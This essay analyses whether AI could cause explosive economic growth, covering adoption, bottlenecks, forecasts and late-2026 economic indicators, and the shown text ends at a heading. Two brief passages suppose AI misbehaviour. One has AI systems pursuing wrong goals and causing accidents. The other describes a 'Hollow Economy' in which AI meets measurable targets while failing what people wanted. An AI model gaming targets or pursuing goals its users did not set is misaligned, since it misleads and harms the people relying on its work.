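According to AI Frontiers, economies took 40 years to adopt electricity and 20 to adopt computers. Part of the delay comes from fixed costs. Training an AI system for a particular job costs a small firm as much as a large one, but the large firm can use it more. *AI and Scale* (2026) models this for computer vision, using US data and a training experiment to estimate the costs. It projects that 23 percent of firms will have automated visual tasks by 2035. These firms would employ 60 percent of workers, because large firms adopt first.

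Jobs are also harder to automate than tasks. Luis Garicano argues in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* that AI could automate most of a job's tasks without eliminating the job. Radiology is a well-known example. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans.

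If AI brings a one-time gain in output, slow adoption can keep growth from ever becoming explosive. A fourfold gain produces average growth of 30 percent a year only if it arrives within about five years, and a hundredfold gain only if it arrives within about 18. If machines can eventually do everything, including research, slow adoption only delays explosive growth. AI might shorten the delay by handling paperwork and technical integration, and new firms could shorten it by organising themselves around AI from the start.

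### Resources and construction times

AI will not create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes in summarising Jones's argument. Erdil and Besiroglu also list energy and capital among the inputs that may be hard to increase quickly. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, if an input accounts for 5 percent of costs and cannot grow while everything else becomes unlimited, output could rise at most 20-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, or 3.6-fold with 0.3. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would reach the first ceiling in about eleven years and the second in about five.

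Scarce resources could therefore let explosive growth begin but end it early. Energy supply can grow, and better technology can reduce the energy needed per unit of output, so the limits on output would rise over time. But if output needed energy in nearly fixed proportion, 30 percent growth in a year would still require energy supply and efficiency to rise by a combined 30 percent.

Construction times could limit growth for longer. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years in adding AI workers reduce growth only slightly. Delays reduce growth more in the AK model if all capital takes time to build. Suppose an economy saves 40 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital each year and has machines that produce output worth their purchase price in a year. If new machines start work immediately, the economy grows by 35 percent a year. With a one-year gap between paying for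 machines and using them, it grows by 27 percent a year, and with a three-year gap, by 19 percent.

Construction delays reduce growth because the new machines that come into use today were funded by an earlier, smaller economy. Growth stays lower for as long as the delays persist. Explosive growth would therefore probably require robots and better designs to shorten construction, or an economy that relied mainly on equipment it could build quickly.

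### What would people buy?

If AI lowered wages, many people might be unable to afford the extra output, and firms would have less reason to invest in producing it. Owners of AI companies could spend or invest their gains instead, but there might be a limit to how much they want to buy. Building machines that build other machines is worthwhile only if somebody eventually wants what they make. Governments could solve much of this problem by taxing the gains and distributing them. Jones observes that if AI changes everything, there would be an enormous amount to redistribute.

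A lack of desire for more goods seems unlikely to limit growth at first, because most people are much poorer than the wealthier residents of rich countries. At 30 percent growth, world output per person would take almost nine years to rise from roughly $13,500 to $135,000. Weak demand would therefore come mainly from how the gains are shared. It could delay explosive growth but would not obviously prevent it.

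A preference for human services would be harder to overcome. Garicano reports Imas's argument that as AI makes cognitive work cheap, spending will move to goods and services that people value partly because they come from humans. Suppose people spend half their income on such services and the quantity supplied does not grow. For total output to grow by 30 percent, everything else would have to grow by 60 percent. If human services made up four fifths of spending, everything else would have to grow by 150 percent.

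This is Baumol's cost disease again, but caused by people's preference for human services, so better machines would not remove it. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the objection may underestimate AI that can replace people in a wide range of work. People would also have to keep preferring human services when they were far more expensive. Many customers might choose a human waiter at twice the price of a robot, but fewer would at a hundred times the price. Such preferences could greatly slow growth once most spending went to human services, but the economy could still grow explosively for years before then.

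### Regulation, accidents and attacks

Some rules create weak links in particular industries. AI Frontiers notes that before a hospital can use AI to read scans, it must deal with medical device rules, malpractice liability, insurance payment codes and professional licensing boards. If such rules held back health care and education while other sectors advanced, those two would take a growing share of spending and slow overall growth.

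Governments could prevent explosive growth by restricting the development of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think this would probably require lasting cooperation between countries, because a country would gain a lot by abandoning the restrictions and the cost of training a given AI system keeps falling. If a country producing a quarter of world output allowed AI and grew by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, after ten years it would produce more than three quarters of world output, and gross world product would be growing by about 24 percent a year. Restrictions in some countries would therefore delay explosive global growth more than prevent it, unless those countries controlled something essential, such as advanced chips.

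Accidents and attacks could also slow growth or end it. If the economy would otherwise grow by 15 percent a year, cyberattacks would have to destroy about an additional 4 percent of output every year to keep growth at 10 percent. A single attack whose damage was quickly repaired would matter much less. However, Jones warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI and may speed up the risks, because damage to one essential part of the economy can stop the rest. His examples are attacks on the financial system and on a virology laboratory. A severe enough disaster could end growth permanently, and even a smaller one might persuade governments to impose strict rules that firms had avoided.

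Problems with alignment could also hold growth back. If AI systems often pursued the wrong goals, careful firms would keep them away from important work. Careless firms might use them anyway, which would allow faster growth at first but make a large accident more likely.

### What GDP leaves out

Moll and Imas add that GDP, which already leaves out many free digital goods, may not fully capture what people gain from AI. GDP can also overstate progress. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Hollow Economy" in which AI systems do well on measurable targets but fail to deliver what people wanted. If customers pay for a report that looks sound but is wrong, GDP counts the payment. And if an economy saved 40 percent of its output to build more machines, that share of measured output would not immediately benefit anyone.

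Health may be the largest omission. Conversable Economist suggests that longer, healthier lives could matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on growth. Jones uses a standard estimate that people value avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at about $100,000, more than a year of US output per person. If AI found a cheap treatment that reduced the risk by that much, GDP would include only the treatment's price, and GDP could fall if patients then needed less hospital care.

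## What do economists, AI companies and forecasters expect?

Published growth figures come in three kinds that are easy to confuse. A prediction is what somebody expects. A conditional forecast is what they expect if something happens, such as rapid progress in AI. A scenario is what would follow from chosen assumptions, whether or not they are likely.

Two recent studies give the most detailed figures. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked five groups for predictions and conditional forecasts of US growth. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built three scenarios for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The table compares their results with estimates that Cunningham collected and public statements that Moll and Imas quote.

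| Who | Date | Quantity | Period or condition | Figure | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | 2024 | AI's addition to US TFP growth | Next 10 years | At most 0.07 points a year | Prediction |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 2025 | AI's addition to US GDP growth | To 2035 | 0.15 points a year | Prediction |
| OECD | 2025 | AI's addition to growth in output per worker, US and UK | Next 10 years | 0.4–1.3 points a year | Range of scenarios |
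| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | AI's addition to growth in US output per worker | 10 years after wide adoption | 1.5 points a year | Conditional forecast |
| Karger and colleagues, group medians | 2026 | US GDP growth | 2025–29 | 2.4–2.5% | Prediction |
| Karger and colleagues, group medians | 2026 | US GDP growth | 2045–49, after rapid AI progress | 3.5–5.3% | Conditional forecast |
| Korinek and colleagues | 2026 | US GDP growth | Year to January 2030 | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% | Three scenarios |
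| Dario Amodei | Quoted 2026 | Economic growth | With powerful AI | 10–15% | Public statement |
| Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh | 2024 | Output growth | Full automation within 20 years | 18% | Scenario |
| *GATE* | 2025 | GWP growth | By 2035 | 30% | Scenario |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Quoted 2026 | Economic growth | With powerful AI | 30% or more | Public statement |

The first four figures are additions to the growth that would happen anyway, and the rest are totals. A scenario may also differ from what its author predicts. *GATE*'s lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

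### A survey of five groups

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate forecasts in past contests, mostly about geopolitics. Most results combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts".

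Respondents, who took eight hours on average, first predicted growth given everything they believed about AI, then predicted it assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. It is also as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average, superforecasters 13 percent and the public 18 percent.

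| Group | Growth expected in 2045–49 | Growth in 2045–49 after rapid AI progress | 10th to 90th percentile, rapid progress | Chance of growth above 10%, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 5.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 7.4% |

The median growth forecast for 2025–29 was about 2.5 percent in every group. The economists therefore expect slightly more growth than most official and private forecasts, which are around 2 percent for the same years. Under rapid AI progress, the experts' forecasts rise to around 4 percent, roughly the average US growth rate between 1951 and 1973. No group's median is close to 30 percent, but the increase in the economists' forecast from 2.5 to 3.5 percent would make the US economy 25 percent larger by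 2050.

The median forecasts leave out small chances of extreme outcomes. Assuming rapid AI progress, economists think growth above 10 percent in 2045–49 (5.0 percent) is about as likely as a shrinking economy (4.4 percent). Without that assumption, the chance of growth above 10 percent falls to between 0.4 percent for superforecasters and 1.4 percent for AI experts. These chances are approximate because Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to three points from each person's forecast, and a bell curve gives little weight to extreme outcomes. The figures are also for five-year averages, so a single year of very fast growth might not lift the average above 10 percent.

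The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists economists' reasons for expecting so little growth from such capable AI, including slow adoption, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. Several pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles. Some in this group doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure, or that the United States would still exist.

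Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent (147) completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the list of especially well-known economists. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled answers towards those rates. These are good reasons to distrust the exact medians, but the bias would have to be enormous to hide a general expectation of explosive growth.

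The rapid scenario specifies what AI can do in 2030, but not how many robots or chips there are or how much less they cost than a human worker. Explosive growth in models of full automation depends on these quantities, so the scenario is less extreme than it might seem. Still, the longer-term forecasts allow at least fifteen years for building machines, so economists who expect 3.5 percent growth must also expect lasting obstacles.

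### From tasks to growth rates

Acemoglu's estimate is near the bottom of the range. He takes 20 percent of US work tasks to be exposed to AI and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, which is 4.6 percent of all tasks. He also assumes that AI saves 27 percent of labour costs on each automated task. Multiplying 4.6 percent by that saving and by labour's share of total costs, a little over half, gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade. In August 2026 Acemoglu still saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, according to Fortune (2026).

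The OECD's economists assume similar savings, 30 percent per task, but also count the gains to other industries when their supplies become cheaper. Their estimates are several times higher than Acemoglu's, but still far below double-digit growth.

Korinek and colleagues use the same kind of multiplication with a wider range of inputs. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could do about 14 percent of the work tasks in the US economy, and that people used it for about a tenth of those, or about 1.4 percent of all tasks. Their three scenarios start from these estimates and diverge by 2030.

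| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on those tasks | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| AI use that replaces a person instead of assisting one | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
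| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |

In the modest scenario, AI does about as many tasks by 2030 as Acemoglu expects it to take over in a decade, and the two estimates of AI's total effect are similar. The extreme scenario would require AI's share of tasks to grow about 21-fold in three and a half years.

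Higher productivity explains less than half of the extra output in the extreme scenario. Total factor productivity is 13 percent higher than without AI, and most of the remaining gain comes from a capital stock that is 56 percent larger. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors respond strongly to higher returns, because chips and data centres attract money worldwide and take only a year or two to build. With a much weaker response, GDP would be 21 percent higher instead of 32 percent. If investors supplied any amount of capital at today's rate of return, GDP would be 43 percent higher.

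The 15.4 percent growth rate is for a single year, when AI is spreading quickly from task to task. That source of growth would run out once AI did all the cognitive work, and the model contains little to replace it. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason the scenarios stop at 2030. Automated research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues call this effect "likely a lower bound" because they omit some of the feedback between research and automation.

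Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* also attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios and describes them all as compatible with current data. It reports that some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that are already visible. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

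The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) makes a different criticism, that such studies calculate how much more an economy could produce but seldom address what people would want the extra output for. This criticism matters most in the extreme scenario, where almost 12 percent of workers are unemployed but the model has no way for unemployment to reduce spending and so slow growth.

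The form of a question also seems to affect the answer. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. When they put the answers into their model, the median result was growth of 5.3 percent in the year to 2030, which corresponds to an average of about 3.4 percent a year from 2024. Members of the public in the other survey, who predicted growth directly, gave 2.4 percent for 2025–29. The surveys covered different people at different times, but the gap suggests that many people expect capable AI without expecting the growth that a standard model predicts from it.

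### When AI arrives and when growth follows

People debating growth often cite forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, but these are not forecasts of growth. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", moved its dates much closer. All the contributors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

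A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May 2026 gave much later dates for a different milestone. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", published that June, asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Some of the gap comes from the difference in milestones, since AI could master AI research well before it could do every office job. The panel also answered half a year earlier, in a fast-moving field.

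Even a correct forecast of when such AI will arrive would not establish when fast growth will begin. Davidson allowed a gap of up to two decades between the two, so if the AI arrived in 2027, explosive growth might not begin until 2047. Many economists expect no explosive growth at all. In February 2026, another panel answered the questions from the survey by Karger and colleagues. It gave rapid AI progress a higher probability than the original respondents had, but its economic forecasts were nearly the same.

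### A bet with a deadline

MacAskill's side and Moll's have bet on their disagreement, which official statistics can settle by early 2034. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill has staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll, and Albanie and Cohen have each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. The stakes total $60,000 against $240,000 and rise with consumer prices. MacAskill's winnings would go to charity.

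MacAskill's side wins as soon as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis reports a quarter with the required 15 percent growth in output per person. If a release shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate. Later revisions do not change the result.

Under the extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would narrowly win in 2030. Korinek and colleagues report growth as a logarithmic rate, and their 15.4 percent equals ordinary growth of about 16.6 percent, or roughly 16 percent per person.

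The implied probability of 20 percent is a break-even point rather than a shared estimate. Someone who risks one dollar to win four should expect to profit if the chance of winning is above 20 percent, and the other side should expect to profit if it is below. MacAskill's side may need more confidence than that, because an extra $100,000 would matter less to people who had become much richer and might be worth nothing after a catastrophe. The earlier bet between Barnett and Sanders in *Explosive Growth Bet* reduces the first problem. Its stakes are $1,000 and $4,000 worth of shares in a stock market fund, which would probably rise in a boom.

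### Why people disagree about the same AI

Cunningham concluded from his list of forecasts that the dispute is mainly about how capable AI will become, since the forecasters mostly agree on the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' growth forecasts. For 2025–29, about 79 percent of the variation came from individual economists' uncertainty about growth within a given AI scenario, 16 percent from disagreement between economists about growth within the same scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario would happen. The pattern for 2045–49 was almost the same.

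This is strong evidence about economists, but it does not entirely refute Cunningham. Two people who both assume "rapid" progress may imagine quite different machines, and the most optimistic people in the AI industry may expect AI far beyond anything in the survey. Cunningham compared economists with these optimists, while the calculation compares economists with one another. But the AI experts in the survey, asked to assume the same scenario, gave a median of 5.3 percent, which is higher than the economists' 3.5 percent but far below 30.

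Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the disagreement comes from what people believed before they heard any of the arguments. It first cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent. The two groups then read each other's reasons, and could earn rewards for correctly predicting what the other group would say. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' was still 25 percent.

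The institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise their opponents' arguments to the opponents' satisfaction, and their forecasts still did not converge. The debate has changed little since 2023, when Clancy and Besiroglu argued in *The Great Inflection?* over whether AI would break with historical growth rates. In the Asterisk essay, a sceptic who has been part of these discussions for years concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak and give people little reason to abandon beliefs they formed over a lifetime, mostly from evidence unrelated to AI.

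Sceptics and optimists about explosive growth can see the same weak evidence and still disagree. Suppose a sceptic gives explosive growth a 5 percent chance, an optimist gives it 25 percent, and both see evidence that is twice as likely to appear if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic should move to about 10 percent and the optimist to 40. The evidence would have to be 19 times as likely to bring the sceptic to even odds, and economic models rarely provide evidence that strong. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, for example, growth explodes under some assumptions and stays ordinary under others, so a reader's conclusion depends largely on which assumptions they already found plausible.

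This explains why debate changes few minds, but it explains less well where people's initial beliefs come from. Weak links, which Coey blames for the divide, may partly explain those beliefs. Someone who has studied decades of slow adoption will probably start with a high estimate of how much weak links matter, and the existing arguments are not strong enough to change that estimate much.

### Incentives and track records

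AI companies raise money more easily if investors expect AI to transform the economy. Academic economists have a milder incentive to predict low growth, since a forecast of 30 percent could damage their reputations and one of 2.5 percent probably would not. Neither incentive explains the survey very well. AI experts predicted growth of only 3 percent for 2045–49, and superforecasters and the public, who have little to gain either way, gave similar figures. Incentives may better explain why people like Amodei publicly predict much faster growth than the typical AI expert does.

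The conclusions do not divide clearly by funder either. Open Philanthropy paid for the survey by Karger and colleagues, and it also published Davidson's assessment, in which explosive growth is much more likely. Survey participants received payment for their time and prizes for well-argued answers, but no direct reward for accuracy.

Investors have money at stake. If they expected to be many times richer soon, they would have less reason to save now, and interest rates should rise. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet appeared in interest rates. Most investors probably did not share those expectations, though they could be wrong.

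Nobody has a track record on explosive growth, because the forecast dates are still in the future. The nearest evidence is how forecasters have revised their dates. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's median date for AI that would raise world growth to at least 20 percent a year was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates earlier in its latest revision. Both revisions suggest that AI progress surprised even people who expected a lot of it, but they do not show that explosive growth would follow.

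Economists who expect growth to continue at about its usual rate have long been right about the United States. But repeating the previous decade's average would have worked about as well, and that method could not have predicted a break from the trend. Extrapolations that assume acceleration have done worse so far. Roodman's equation, for example, gave a growth rate for 2019 that was far too high. Superforecasters earned their reputation in contests whose questions could be settled quickly, which is weak evidence that they can forecast growth decades ahead.

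The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare its respondents' predictions with what happens. By 2030 this should show who judged AI progress best, but it will show much less about who judged growth best, because every group predicted almost the same growth rate for 2025–29. Even assuming rapid AI progress, their forecasts for those years range only from 3.3 to 3.7 percent. The bet on growth of 15 percent by the end of 2033 separates the two sides far more clearly.

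## Is there any sign of an acceleration yet?

Machines that could replace most workers would change other economic statistics long before growth reached 30 percent a year. Investment in computing would take a growing share of output, income would shift from workers to the owners of capital, and productivity growth would rise. If AI research speeds itself up first, the earliest signs would appear inside AI companies and in the price of AI, perhaps years before output responded. People who expect weak links to hold growth back also predict cheap AI and heavy investment, but they expect productivity to keep growing at about its usual rate.

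An investment boom is consistent with every view about explosive growth, so productivity is a better test of whether growth is accelerating. In late 2026 the United States is having such a boom and AI is getting cheaper extremely fast, but US productivity growth is close to its average since 1947.

### Nordhaus's tests

In 2021 Nordhaus published a set of tests for whether an economy is approaching a singularity. He reasoned that if computers get cheaper and the elasticity of substitution is above one, capital earns a growing share of income, and computers and software make up a growing share of capital. Because these inputs improve fastest, productivity growth accelerates as their weight in the economy increases.

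Nordhaus tested whether capital can easily replace labour and whether five measures were rising: productivity growth, capital's share of income, the share of computers and software in capital, the ratio of capital to output, and productivity gains that official statistics miss. He concluded that the singularity was not near, because productivity growth had not accelerated and the two shares were rising too slowly to suggest a sharp change soon.

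The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses twelve indicators, including three of these tests. In its ratings of 1 July 2026, the lab found no decisive evidence of a transformation.

| Evidence for explosive growth | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; real interest rates; growth in electricity generation |
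| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, output per hour and energy use; capital's share of costs along the supply chain, both for electronics and for the industry where it is highest |
| Contradictory | None |

The supply-chain indicators measure how much of each dollar spent on a product eventually goes to owners of capital, including the owners of its suppliers. At 100 percent, machines would make machines without human work, as in an industrial explosion. The share is flat or slightly falling in electronics, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak earlier this century.

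The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they sound. For each indicator, the lab simulates the values that would be normal if its trend had stopped in 2010, and gives a strong rating if the actual value is above 95 percent of them. An indicator can therefore get a strong rating by continuing to rise at its old pace, as both of these did.

The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output as an indicator because it could rise or fall. Firms may build data centres before they use them fully, which raises the ratio, but the ratio would probably fall in a fully automated economy with explosive growth.

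More recent figures also show income moving towards capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that workers received 52.7 percent of the output of US businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. The evidence on capital prices is mixed. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), reports that the cost of computation on leading AI chips has dropped sharply, but that memory is becoming a constraint as AI models grow.

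### Output and productivity

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Single quarters are a poor guide to the trend. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Over the four quarters from then through the third quarter of 2026, growth was about 2.2 percent. Estimates collected in late November in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) point to a slowdown to 2.9 percent in the last quarter of 2026.

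Productivity looks similar. The table gives growth in output per hour for US businesses outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, annualised | 4.9% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade, but only to its long-run average. Productivity grew much faster in some parts of the economy, including corporations outside finance, where it rose 5.0 percent over the year, according to a preliminary estimate. In manufacturing, however, output per hour fell by 0.1 percent, so there is no sign yet of robots transforming factories.

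The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who leads the Stanford lab, was more optimistic in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that US productivity had risen by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. He argued that the economy was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. As support, Fortune cited weak job growth and a forecast that GDP was growing at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025. GDP actually grew at a rate of 0.2 percent, so output at the end of the year was almost 1 percent lower than the forecast implied. This weakens the case for a surge in productivity in 2025.

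If AI were speeding up economic growth, productivity growth should increase most in the industries that can use AI most. Soto and colleagues compared industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity grows faster in highly exposed industries such as information and finance, but the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly steady. They think the economy is still building AI infrastructure, and note that productivity gains from earlier technologies of this kind came years after the investment.

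### Investment without much use

Businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5 percent of US GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. This spending has risen fast since the end of 2024, while software investment has stayed on its old trend, according to Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter, by the first official estimate, and that home building shrank, partly because data centres were competing with it for resources.

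AI investment may still grow a lot. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that it will average about 3.6 percent of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than canals, railways or electrification took in their booms. Goldman Sachs expects it to stay within the range of earlier technology booms even if spending in 2027 is well above current forecasts. Both projections are far below the quarter of world output that the planner in the GATE model spends.

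This spending adds less to US growth than its size suggests, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports from spending. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve estimate that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent growth in the first quarter of 2026, with imports holding the contribution down. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The calculation excludes data centre and power station construction.

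Adoption is rising more slowly than investment. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026). In McKinsey's survey "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This is higher than the Census figure for AI use because the two surveys cover different companies.

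Workers have adopted generative AI faster than their employers. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate that 41 percent of US workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier. But only about 13 percent of working-age adults used it every day. With such light use, even large savings on individual tasks would barely affect national productivity. Flat productivity is therefore weak evidence about what AI could do if firms used it heavily.

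### Cheaper AI and faster research

The cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research for Epoch AI. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with the cheapest suitable model. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. By comparison, the price of computing has fallen about 1.5-fold a year, and lithium battery prices have fallen even more slowly.

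The fall is steepest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to about fivefold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to useful work, which may require several attempts and a person to check the result.

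Even a price fall this large can have little effect on GDP. If firms spend 0.5 percent of GDP on AI and its price falls 13-fold, they could buy the same amount for 92 percent less, which would free resources worth about 0.46 percent of GDP. A second 13-fold fall would free less than 0.04 percent. Larger gains have to come from using AI for new tasks, so the economic effect depends more on adoption than on price.

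There is less evidence on how much AI speeds up research inside AI companies. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November 2026 mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. The size of such an estimate depends on whether it covers programming alone or research as a whole. If programming takes 40 percent of researchers' time and AI makes it five times faster, research as a whole becomes only about 1.5 times faster, and less if researchers then have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

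A real speed-up should eventually make AI improve faster, and prices offer a rough check on whether it has. Roodman and Bye find coarser evidence that prices have been falling 13-fold a year since late 2021. That is very fast progress, but the rate has been steady, and AI companies were rapidly adding staff and computing power throughout. A self-sustaining acceleration would be easier to recognise if the yearly fall grew to 30-fold or 50-fold without staff and computing power growing any faster. Prices also lag behind research, so they could miss a speed-up that began only in the past few months.

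### What interest rates imply

Official statistics describe the past, but interest rates depend partly on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, and people who expect to die soon have less reason to save at all. Lenders would therefore demand a higher return. A standard equation expresses this as:

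real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of death + θ × expected growth in consumption

Here θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Still with θ at 1, and with impatience of 1 percent and no risk of death, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. A 5 percent yearly risk of human extinction would add about five percentage points to the real rate.

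The effect is much smaller when investors are unsure whether explosive growth will happen. Suppose they expect consumption to grow by 2 percent a year for the next decade, but see a 20 percent chance that it will grow by 30 percent a year in the last five years. With θ at 1, this chance raises the ten-year real rate by about 1.5 points. A 50 percent chance raises it by about 4.5 points. Rates can therefore show that investors do not consider explosive growth likely within ten years, but investors could still see a small chance of it.

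When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in 2023, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. Rates have since become somewhat more consistent with faster growth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes the ten-year real rate on US government bonds as elevated but not clearly outside its historical range. It counts this as mild evidence, after rating it neutral in an earlier version of its tracker.

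Higher interest rates have other possible causes. Brown reports that consumer prices rose by 3.8 percent in the year to October 2026, which could lead the Federal Reserve to raise rates further. Building data centres also requires a lot of borrowing, which can push up rates even if nobody expects explosive growth.

The absence of very high interest rates is also hard to interpret. Investors may not have thought much about explosive growth, and the few who expect it may not have enough money to move the market for government bonds. Investors have little reason to bet on extinction, because they would not be alive to use the winnings. People who expect a transformation might also save more, which would push rates down, if they think their income afterwards will depend on the wealth they held before it.

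Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, someone who expects AI to produce expensive treatments that add decades of healthy life has a reason to save for them. The equation also assumes that savers will share in the growth, and those who expect most of the gains to go to other people have no reason to save less. Given these objections, interest rates are weak evidence about when AI will arrive, but they are still useful evidence that few investors are acting as if explosive growth were imminent.

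### What to watch

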